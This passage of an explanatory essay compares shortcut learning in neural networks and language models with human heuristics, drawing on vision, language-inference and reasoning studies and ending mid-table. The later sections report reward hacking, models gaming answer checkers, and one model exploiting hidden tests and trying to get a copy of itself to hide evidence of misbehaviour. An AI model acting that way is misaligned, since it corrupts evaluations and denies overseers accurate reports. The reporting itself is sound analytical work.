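# Language models' shortcuts and human heuristics: whether they differ in kind

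## What the question asks

People and machine-learning systems both answer questions using cues that merely tend to go with the answer. A program that labels pictures may identify cows by the grass around them. A person asked which of two cities is larger may choose the one whose name sounds familiar. Psychologists call the person's rule a heuristic, roughly a rule that ignores some of the information and is often good enough, and many consider it a sensible way to save effort. Computer scientists call the program's rule a shortcut and usually consider it a defect. Whether heuristics and shortcuts are different things matters most in a dispute about language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics take these models' shortcuts as evidence that the models do not reason, and others answer that human thinking is full of the same thing.

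### Cows and cities

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For cows at the seaside, it returned water and beach, and the closest it came to "cow" was "mammal". Because a few pictures are weak evidence, the researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animals in new pictures from those places and 41% in pictures from nine other places, although the species were the same and in a similar mix. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8% and 20%, but the error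 rate still more than doubled at the new places.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that if cows stand on grass in most of the training pictures, a model can successfully label cows by detecting grass.

The city example is older. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego. All of the Germans did, though about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with a rule they call the recognition heuristic: if you recognise only one of two objects, infer that it ranks higher on the quantity in question. The Americans could not use the rule because they knew both names. Neither could the other half of the Germans, so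 the anecdote is better as an illustration of the rule than as evidence for it. In a larger test, 22 Chicago students compared pairs of German cities, and when they knew only one name they chose that city 90% of the time on average. The rule works because big cities come up more often in newspapers and conversation, so recognising a name is some evidence of the city's size.

### How a language model gets its rules

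Both examples involve a decision rule, meaning any mapping from inputs to answers that a person or a model follows, whether or not anyone has written it down. Nobody wrote the classifier's rule, which is stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how strongly its simple computing units affect one another.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Training begins with more or less random weights. A training program feeds the network text, mostly written by people, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode rules that predict text well.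 Developers then usually train the model further, on sample answers and on scores for its own answers.

When a rule that a teacher would approve of and another rule happen to give the same outputs on the training text, no one chooses between them. Which one the learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, which is everything that makes it favor one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

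Training a language model to predict the next token can affect how it performs on tasks that seem to have nothing to do with prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the right answer was 29. An ordinary counting procedure is no harder to carry out for 29 than for 30, but "30" appears more often in written text, which presumably explains the gap. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores don't show how well newer models count.

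How well a rule does depends on its environment, which is the distribution of problems it meets, including the statistical relations among their features and the payoffs for answers. Farm photographs are one environment for the grass rule, and holiday snapshots from the coast are another. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the cases a learner got a rule from and the cases it later applies the rule to, as between the old camera sites and the new ones. For the city rule, a new question about the same cities can change the environment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) give figures for Swiss cities in *The recognition heuristic*, their review of a decade of research. Name recognition is right in 86% of the pairs where it applies when used to judge which city has more people, but in only 51%, about chance, when used to compare their distances from the centre of Switzerland.

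### The dispute over language models

Critics take a model's failures under distribution shift as a sign that it isn't reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) states the criterion behind this view, that a model that truly understands the concepts in a problem and how to manipulate them should cope with changes to the problem's surface. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects findings that models fall short of this criterion. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, and minor formatting changes that preserve meaning can drastically alter a model's accuracy. On this view the models are pattern matching, which means they answer based on how similar the whole problem, including its content, is to patterns they have already learned. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares this to a student who has seen many example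 solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format.

The same work, citing Floridi and Nobre, also sets out a stricter position, on which any appearance of reasoning in a language model is an illusion on the user's side because the model has no beliefs or understanding with which to infer anything. This position does not depend on errors, so a model that made none would not refute it. Because the argument from shortcuts does rest on errors, evidence about how people err can count against it.

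Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) present such evidence in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. People who can state how to tell odd numbers from even ones still sometimes call 798 odd, and people who apply a logical rule correctly in one setting often misapply it in another. Studdiford and Lupyan think the critics' contrast assumes that human reasoning relies on world models, which are internal representations that preserve the structure of a situation and can be reused with any objects. They illustrate the difference with a puzzle in which Chicago is north of a man called Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of him, and the same is true of a painting if it replaces Chicago in the puzzle. Someone with a world model of compass directions should find the two versions equally easy, but someone who matches patterns may not, because a painting suggests an indoor scene, where people seldom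 think about compass directions. Studdiford and Lupyan report that people do better on the Chicago version.

*Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the 2020 paper on shortcut learning, ends with a more light-hearted statement of the same view, that people too have memorised exam material when they should have tried to understand it.

Both sides accept that language models get some questions wrong. They disagree about what people do when they get such questions right, and about how much an error reveals about the process that produced it.

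### What a difference in kind could be

A claim that two systems differ in kind means little unless it specifies in what respect. The computational neuroscientist David Marr provided a standard way to separate the possible respects. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, and explains them with a supermarket cash register.

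The most abstract level is the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same whether paid for together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition. The next level down is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers and a series of steps, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The lowest level is the physical realisation, in wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same procedure as the register, in very different hardware.

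Ku and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models. With the person and the cities added, it looks like this:

| Level | Cash register | Person comparing two cities | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem solved | Add up the prices | Infer which city has more people from what memory holds | Predict the next token |
| Procedure | Add digits from the right and carry | Choose the familiar name if only one is familiar | Mostly unknown; researchers infer it from errors and from experiments on the network |
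| Physical realisation | Wires and transistors | Brain | Weights and units of an artificial network, run on chips |

People and models plainly differ at the bottom level, but little follows from that, as the example of the child with the pencil shows. Most of the dispute is about the procedure. If people and models differ in kind at that level, they reach their answers by different sorts of process; if they differ only in degree, they use the same sort of process, but one goes wrong more often or in more places.

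We cannot decide between these from correct answers alone. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the paint's colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The story reached Geirhos and colleagues by personal communication, so it serves only as an illustration. The essay in The Gradient uses the term "same strategy assumption" for the assumption that a performance like ours must come from a procedure like ours.

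### Four tests

Evidence on four points can help answer the question: whether people and models make the same errors, whether the same pressures select their rules, whether both can notice and replace a failing rule, and whether observers judge both by the same standard.

Errors are informative because, as Marr observed, different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely on evidence of this sort. The account addressed the right problem, but experiments on human perception showed that the brain did not solve it that way. For language models, overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. In the card task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and choose which cards they must turn over to check it. Many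 wrongly pick the two cards that the rule mentions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that models, like people, do better when the rule is realistic. But the models made that typical human error less often than people did, and more often chose a card on which P is false, which cannot test the rule. The mix of errors also depended somewhat on the scoring method. Even if the errors matched closely, the procedures might still differ, because models learn from human writing and could reproduce a human error without whatever produced it in people.

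The test of selection pressures concerns how a rule arose. Engineers write down a model's training objective, so the pressure on a model is unusually easy to state. A human rule may come from natural selection, feedback from experience or lack of time. Goldstein and Gigerenzer mention wild Norway rats, which prefer food they have smelled on a neighbour's breath, even when the neighbour is sick. The preference seems to be genetic. A rule that lasted because it kept animals from poison would probably fail in different situations from a rule that lasted because it predicted the next word. The difficulty with this test is that the result depends on how broadly one describes the pressure. Both histories fit "whatever reduced error in the past", but only the model's fits "whatever predicted text".

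Noticing and replacing a failing rule is a separate ability from having a good rule to begin with. In the Swiss example, people's judgments agreed with the recognition rule 89% of the time for population but only 54% for distance, so they seem to have sensed that recognizing a name is little help in judging location. In another experiment in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 2011 review, people still largely relied on familiarity to judge the heights of mountains, even though it was nearly useless for the mountains selected. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text of a conversation can change how it answers. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt explicitly asked for criticism. Those models are old, but the result suggests that the test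 needs to distinguish a system that can drop a bad rule when someone else points out the problem from one that finds the problem unaided.

The remaining test concerns the observers, who choose where each rule is tried. The grass rule counts as a failure because somebody tested it on a cow at the beach, and the recognition rule counts as a success because somebody asked about population. If the photographs had all come from farms and the questions had all been about distance, the grass rule would count as the success and the recognition rule as the failure. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution, the rule the designer wanted the learner to acquire, is "in the eye of the beholder". To conclude that a person's rule is good and a model's rule is bad, one would first have to test both in environments chosen on the same principle.

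Nobody has an obvious principle to offer, which raises a second question of whether any standard can rank shortcuts without first specifying the environment in which they are used. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 2011 review states that no known rule is "best in all tasks", and the no-free-lunch theorems make a related claim about learning methods. Yet people rely on standards that sound general, such as preferring the simpler rule or trusting the method with the better record. If such a standard holds everywhere, one can apply it to both people and models without specifying an environment. Otherwise, anyone who calls a rule a good heuristic or a bad shortcut must also specify the environment in which that judgment holds.

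## What makes a rule a shortcut

Calling a rule a shortcut implies that the learner should have learned a different rule. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise by starting with all possible decision rules and discarding them in stages until only the intended solution remains. They illustrate the stages with a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right.

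### Stars and moons

Most possible rules don't work at all. For example, answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails because the pictures of moons contain white pixels too.

Other rules get the training pictures right but fail on new ones, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. An extreme case would be a rule that stores each training picture with its answer and guesses at everything else. Researchers check for overfitting by dividing their pictures at random, training the network on one part and testing it on the other.

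At least three rules pass that check. The network could classify the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. These rules give the same answer for every picture, so only a distribution shift can separate them, not a random division of the same pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues tested their network on stars and moons in other positions, its accuracy fell from high to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

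The table shows how each rule would fare if a tester moved the objects or varied their sizes.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Objects moved | Sizes varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any white pixel means a star | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Store each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Count white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
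| Go by location | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Geirhos and colleagues class location and pixel counting as shortcuts and shape as the intended solution. But a tester who only moved the objects would have accepted pixel counting, and a tester who only varied their sizes would have accepted location. A tester can't learn from the pictures which of these changes to try.

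The network learned the location shortcut because of both the pictures and its own inductive bias. It was a fully connected network, which treats each position in the picture as a separate input. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, would have ruled this shortcut out.

The network also generalised. It could apply its location rule to any number of new pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as generalisation in an unintended direction. Whether the direction is wrong depends on the purpose of the person who set the task. Suppose the pictures came from a control panel on which a symbol's position carried the message and its shape was decoration. A network that had learned shape would then have the shortcut, and it would classify every picture correctly until a star appeared in a corner where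 only moons had appeared before.

Testing for shortcuts also depends on the intended solution. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" recommends tests that have a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that are hard for most current models. Testing a photograph classifier on white noise would be a shift, but the images would have no correct label.

### Whose intention counts

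The anecdote about rats that navigated a maze by the smell of the paint is a harder case than the stars and moons. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats no longer appeared to distinguish colours. From the experimenters' point of view, smell was a shortcut, because they wanted to measure colour vision. But smell identified the right walls as reliably as colour did, and the rats could not know what the maze was meant to measure. The shortcut was therefore at least as much a flaw in the experiment as a flaw in the rats.

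A rule can be a shortcut even if it has never produced an error. Geirhos and colleagues imagine two students, Alice, who has immersed herself in the history of Hannibal, and Bob, who has memorised the chapter. Bob does better on the exam, where students must say whether Hannibal's army had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. The teacher presumably wanted students to understand the period, but the exam rewards recall. Geirhos and colleagues cite educational research that found rote learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams and usually fails on essay questions. If the school never sets an essay, Bob's rule never fails. It's still a shortcut by the definition used here, because there are questions a student could answer by understanding the period but not by memorising the chapter.

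Some features that image classifiers rely on are unintended because nobody knew about them. Geirhos and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, describe fine patterns that are almost invisible to people but highly predictive of what a picture shows. Altering these patterns very slightly can completely change the classifier's answer, while the picture looks the same to a person. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this weakness at least partly to shortcut learning, although the patterns are good evidence in unaltered photographs.

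A medical example suggests that whether people can see or would use a feature doesn't determine whether a rule based on it is a shortcut. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Any radiologist can see the token, but it gives little information about the patient's lungs. Doctors would want to know about a lung pattern that indicated pneumonia in every hospital, even if no radiologist could see it.

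### Can stability replace intention?

The X-ray case suggests defining a shortcut without reference to the designer, as a rule that relies on a feature whose relation to the right answer changes between environments. Researchers call such a feature spurious, and call a feature invariant if the relation stays the same. Grass is a spurious sign of a cow because cows also appear on beaches, where the animal's shape is still a good sign.

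Data alone do not reveal which features are invariant. *ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning invariant features, proves that data pooled from several environments could always have come from another process with different invariant and spurious features. Its example has two features, which we can think of as the shape and colour of a digit. Suppose half of the pictures come from source A and half from source B, and errors in shape and errors in colour are independent.

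| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If shape is invariant: source A | 75% | 80% |
| If shape is invariant: source B | 75% | 90% |
| If colour is invariant: source A | 80% | 85% |
| If colour is invariant: source B | 70% | 85% |
| Both sources pooled, in either case | 75% | 85% |

The pooled figures are the same in both cases, and so is every combination of them. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of the pictures. Someone who has only the pooled pictures can't tell whether colour or shape is the shortcut, however many pictures there are. *ZIN* reports that an existing method can learn the invariant feature once each picture is marked with its source.

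One could try to infer the sources automatically. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes the most revealing way to divide the data, with cases where the spurious feature agrees with the label in one group and cases where it disagrees in another. But this requires knowing the spurious feature beforehand or having a reference model that relies on it. In practice, the reference can be an ordinary trained model. This worked on a standard set of bird pictures, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because it assumes that whatever ordinary training picks up most readily is spurious. In the digit example, ordinary training would favour colour, at 85%, and the assumption would be wrong if colour were the invariant feature.

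Even with a full record of the sources, someone has to choose the range of environments in which a rule must hold. If both sources are farms and the range includes only them, grass counts as invariant. If the range includes environments in which the answers have an arbitrary relation to everything in the picture, no rule holds in all of them, and every rule is a shortcut. The chosen range has to fall between these extremes.

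Requiring a good rule to use only the causes of the answer would exclude too many rules, even though the relation between causes and the answer should persist when other things change. People who judge a city's size by whether they recognise its name are inferring a cause from its effect, as are doctors who infer an infection from a fever. Both inferences can go wrong when circumstances change, but a definition that puts most medical diagnosis in the same class as the grass rule isn't much use for telling good rules from bad ones.

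The definition by invariance therefore still depends on someone's purpose, which guides their choice of environments. But it makes disagreements easier to handle, because researchers can write down the set of environments before they run a test, and critics can argue about whether it's the right one.

### Word overlap and sentence patterns

The best-known shortcuts in language models come from natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, which tests whether a model labels a pair "implies" merely because the sentences share words. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" contains every word of "The actor encouraged the lawyer" but does not imply it. In a subtler item, the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. "Unless the president saw the professor, the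 student waited" does not imply "The student waited."

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on HANS items and other modified items. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the HANS items. The table shows the percentage of clause items the models answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary items | Clause shortcut gives the right answer | Clause shortcut gives the wrong answer |
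| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 77.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 67.5 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 95.9 | 0.8 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B appears to follow the clause rule almost without exception. Its scores on the HANS items can't establish this alone, because a model that answered "implies" to everything would score nearly the same. But LLaMA2-Chat-13B also got 54.3% of the ordinary items right, where a constant answer would have scored about a third. By contrast, ChatGLM3-6B, with worked examples in the prompt, scored 100% and 0% on the HANS items but only 35.6% on the ordinary ones, which suggests that it was giving the same answer regardless of the question.

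GPT-4 did well on HANS and correctly answered every misleading item based on simple word overlap. Yuan and colleagues then added an irrelevant truism, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence. The addition can't change the right answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, probably because "not" and similar words are common in contradictions. With worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 67.3%.

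A model does not necessarily use every pattern that predicts the labels in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out that "never" is associated with contradictions in a large training set for classifying the logical relation between sentences, but that this alone does not show whether a model trained on it uses the word. They had one language model propose surface patterns and another program check which of them predicted the labels. A model then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the logical relation, and they measured whether the classifier's answer changed. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, and confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on, although both had trained on the same examples. In a sentiment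 task, they also found correlations in the data that neither classifier used.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a less obvious shortcut, in which a model uses a sentence's grammatical pattern as a proxy for its subject matter. They further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 sentences based on Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always came in its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same facts, written in the pattern of another kind of fact. The largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, and the smaller models lost 41 to 51 percentage points. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

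The most striking example is a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the experiment with OLMo-2, though, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words were put in the right pattern. The pattern strongly influenced these models, but they usually could not answer from it alone.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on reworded instructions in familiar patterns and 36% in unfamiliar ones. This is weaker evidence than the OLMo-2 experiment because they couldn't see GPT-4o's training data. They instead counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and as unfamiliar if not, so a model that did worse with some wordings for any reason would show a drop. They call the GPT-4o result speculative, and they did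 not test models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Tests from 2026 do include such models. Many of them build on a question that spread on social media in February: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most assistants said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) that even "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model could have learned that driving is the safe answer to questions like this. A model with that rule would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

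They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the answer that people prefer. Their score is the difference

S = P(demanding option | requirement present) − P(demanding option | requirement absent),

where the demanding option is the one that meets the requirement, such as driving. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, even if it always recommends driving and so gets every question of the car-wash type right. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4's figures were 92% and 31%, for a score of 0.61. The best of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, about the same as the human raters, whose score is flattering because their agreement also decided which pairs to keep.

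A second experiment gives more evidence of what the rule might be. Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The distance should make no difference to a model that has grasped why the car must come along. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as in a question about going out for coffee, and the need to wash the car only shifted the curve towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even when the coffee was 10 metres away. It had the intended solution if judged on the original question, but the same kind of rule as the models that failed if judged on the varied distances.

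### Satisfying the scorer

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. They count this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking, as a shortcut. It differs from the location rule, which gave the star-and-moon network correct answers until somebody changed the pictures. The Tetris program had a good score but didn't play well even in the game it had trained on, so comparing the score with the task is enough to expose the shortcut, without any distribution shift.

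Language models can do something similar when their training uses automatic checkers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles that describe some trains, label each as eastbound or westbound, and ask for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a checker that only compares labels accepts. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A list of the old names fails this second check, while the rule about red cars still passes.

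Renaming the trains is a test of invariance in which the choice of environments is hard to dispute, since the puzzle asks for a pattern in the trains' attributes, not their names. OLMo-3 and the GPT-5 models, which had this sort of training, produced lists on some puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which according to Helff and colleagues had not, never did. To see whether the checker was responsible, they trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy whose checker only compared labels increasingly produced answers that failed after renaming, while the copy whose checker used renamed trains hardly ever did. These results come from a single type of puzzle.

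Across the models, 40 of the shortcuts occurred in the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. If shortcuts were only a way of saving computation, we would expect fewer of them at higher effort. Perhaps the model tries for longer to find a general rule and then settles for a list, but the experiment doesn't show what the extra computation was used for.

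*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes a definition that covers both hints and faulty checkers. An answer comes from shortcut reasoning if it passes with the hint or loophole present but fails without it. A tester can apply this definition to a single answer, but it leaves out cases where a model exploits a loophole even though it could have solved the problem properly, because the model would also pass without the loophole.

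A measurement can depend mostly on how such behaviour is counted, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It classes an attempt as cheating if the model gets a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

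| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and the only difference between them is a decision about which solutions count. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model either. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it made no changes to its conclusions because of the review.)

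### When the system can state the task

Nobody told the star-and-moon network to classify by shape, and it could not have learned from its training pictures that people wanted it to. GPT-5.6 Sol was given instructions in words, some of which ruled out the methods it used. Such instructions weaken one excuse for a shortcut, that the data fitted several rules and the learner couldn't know which one people wanted. They also partly specify the intended solution, although they can be unclear too.

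A model can identify a problem and still fail to act on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests full of numbers that could prompt a calculation, such as plans that involve carrying water in a slotted spoon. Some models pointed out the problem and then did the calculation anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 13.5% of the items, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and GLM-5.1 on 44.0%. Wu and colleagues kept items that a model had failed, so these rates don't estimate how often this happens in normal use. Some of these answers might also reflect a kind of politeness towards a user who seems to want a number. However, when asked about the same facts without the distracting task, models often answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these failures.

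A model's correct description of a method does not show that the model used it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found some components that carry out part of the addition and others that work like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. People often describe addition that way, so the model could have learned the description from text, independently of the procedure it used.

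An agent that exploits a scorer may have misunderstood the task, understood it but been unable to do it, or been able to do it and exploited the scorer anyway. Asking the agent to restate the task helps detect a misunderstanding. Closing the loophole and running the task again shows whether the agent could have done the task without it. METR's results don't settle this for GPT-5.6 Sol, because excluding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks. But the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Those attempts are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what people wanted, and they have no counterpart in a network that sorts stars and moons by their position.

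## What makes a rule a heuristic

A heuristic is a rule that leaves out part of the information or part of the computation. We can identify one without knowing which rule somebody wanted the learner to acquire, but we need to know that to call a rule a shortcut. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about why people rely on heuristics and how much doing so reduces accuracy.

### Good enough

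Economists have traditionally described a rational person as someone who finds the best available option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon tried to define rational behaviour for people with limited time, knowledge and computing ability. He proposed that they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. In the procedure described by Gigerenzer and Brighton in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options as they turn up, takes the first one that meets the level, and stops looking.

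Suppose a woman selling her house receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000. If she satisfices, taking the first offer of at least £280,000, she will see five offers on average and sell for an average of £290,000. Raising her minimum to £290,000 would add £5,000 to the average price but double the average number of offers she needs to ten. Whether that is worth it depends on what waiting costs her, and the theory of resource rationality treats such costs as part of the problem. Her minimum also has to suit the market, since she may never sell if offers soon stop coming. Gigerenzer and Brighton list a rapidly shrinking set of options, such as potential mates during an animal's mating season, among the conditions that favour satisficing.

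Simon's argument applies to computers as well as people. Chess has an optimal solution, but Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that no computer or person can find it because it would take far too much computation. A chess program therefore needs heuristics as much as a grandmaster does.

### Useful rules and systematic errors

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) call heuristics "quite useful" but add that they sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". Their first example is the judgment of distance. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it seems. This usually helps, because nearer objects in a scene look sharper than more distant ones. But people often overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good.

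Kahneman and Tversky found errors in how people judge probability. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds before reading the sketch multiplied by how many times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. The starting odds were 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other, so the final odds for any sketch should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

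One sketch described a man called Dick and contained nothing relevant to either job. The correct probability that he was an engineer was 70% in one group and 30% in the other, but both groups said 50%. Participants who had no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%, so they knew how to use the proportions. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people judged by representativeness, meaning how closely the sketch resembled their idea of an engineer.

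The size of this error depends on the sketch. If a sketch is twenty times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the right answers for the two groups are about 98% and 90%. Someone who ignores the proportions will say 95%, which is close to both. The error is much larger when the sketch is uninformative, as Dick's was.

Other heuristics in the 1974 paper skip computation. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little, which Tversky and Kahneman call anchoring.

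Gigerenzer and Brighton object to some of this evidence. Tversky and Kahneman had asked people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V are more common as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first position, which is wrong for all five. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, since words are easier to recall by their first letter. But most consonants are more common in first position, so always answering "first" would be right for most consonants, though wrong for the five the experimenters chose. Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite a later experiment with more letters, in which neither the number of words people could recall nor the speed of recall predicted their judgments.

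This objection doesn't affect the experiment with engineers and lawyers, where the two groups' answers should have differed whatever the sketch was. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that representativeness is a label rather than a procedure. Researchers have used it to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of red and why people expect a basketball player who has just scored several times to score again. A rule precise enough to program couldn't explain such opposite results so easily.

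### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, because its accuracy depends on the structure of the environment. Their approach, which they call ecological rationality, concerns the match between the chooser and the environment, whereas Simon's 1955 paper started with the chooser and left the environment to a later paper.

Their main example is take-the-best, a model of how people judge which of two things ranks higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues with yes-or-no answers, for instance whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue discriminates between two cities if the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Its validity is the proportion of those cases in which it points to the right city:

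validity = correct inferences ÷ possible inferences

If the football cue discriminates in 50 pairs of cities, and the city with the team is larger in 40 of them, its validity is 0.8. Take-the-best then works as follows:

1. Look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates.
3. Choose the object for which the answer is yes.

If no cue discriminates, one has to guess.

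Suppose that a city's size is a weighted sum of three cues, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. City A has only the most important cue, so its profile is (1,0,0), and city B has only the other two, (0,1,1). The table compares take-the-best with tallying, a heuristic that counts the yes answers and ignores the weights.

| | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 4, 3, 2 |
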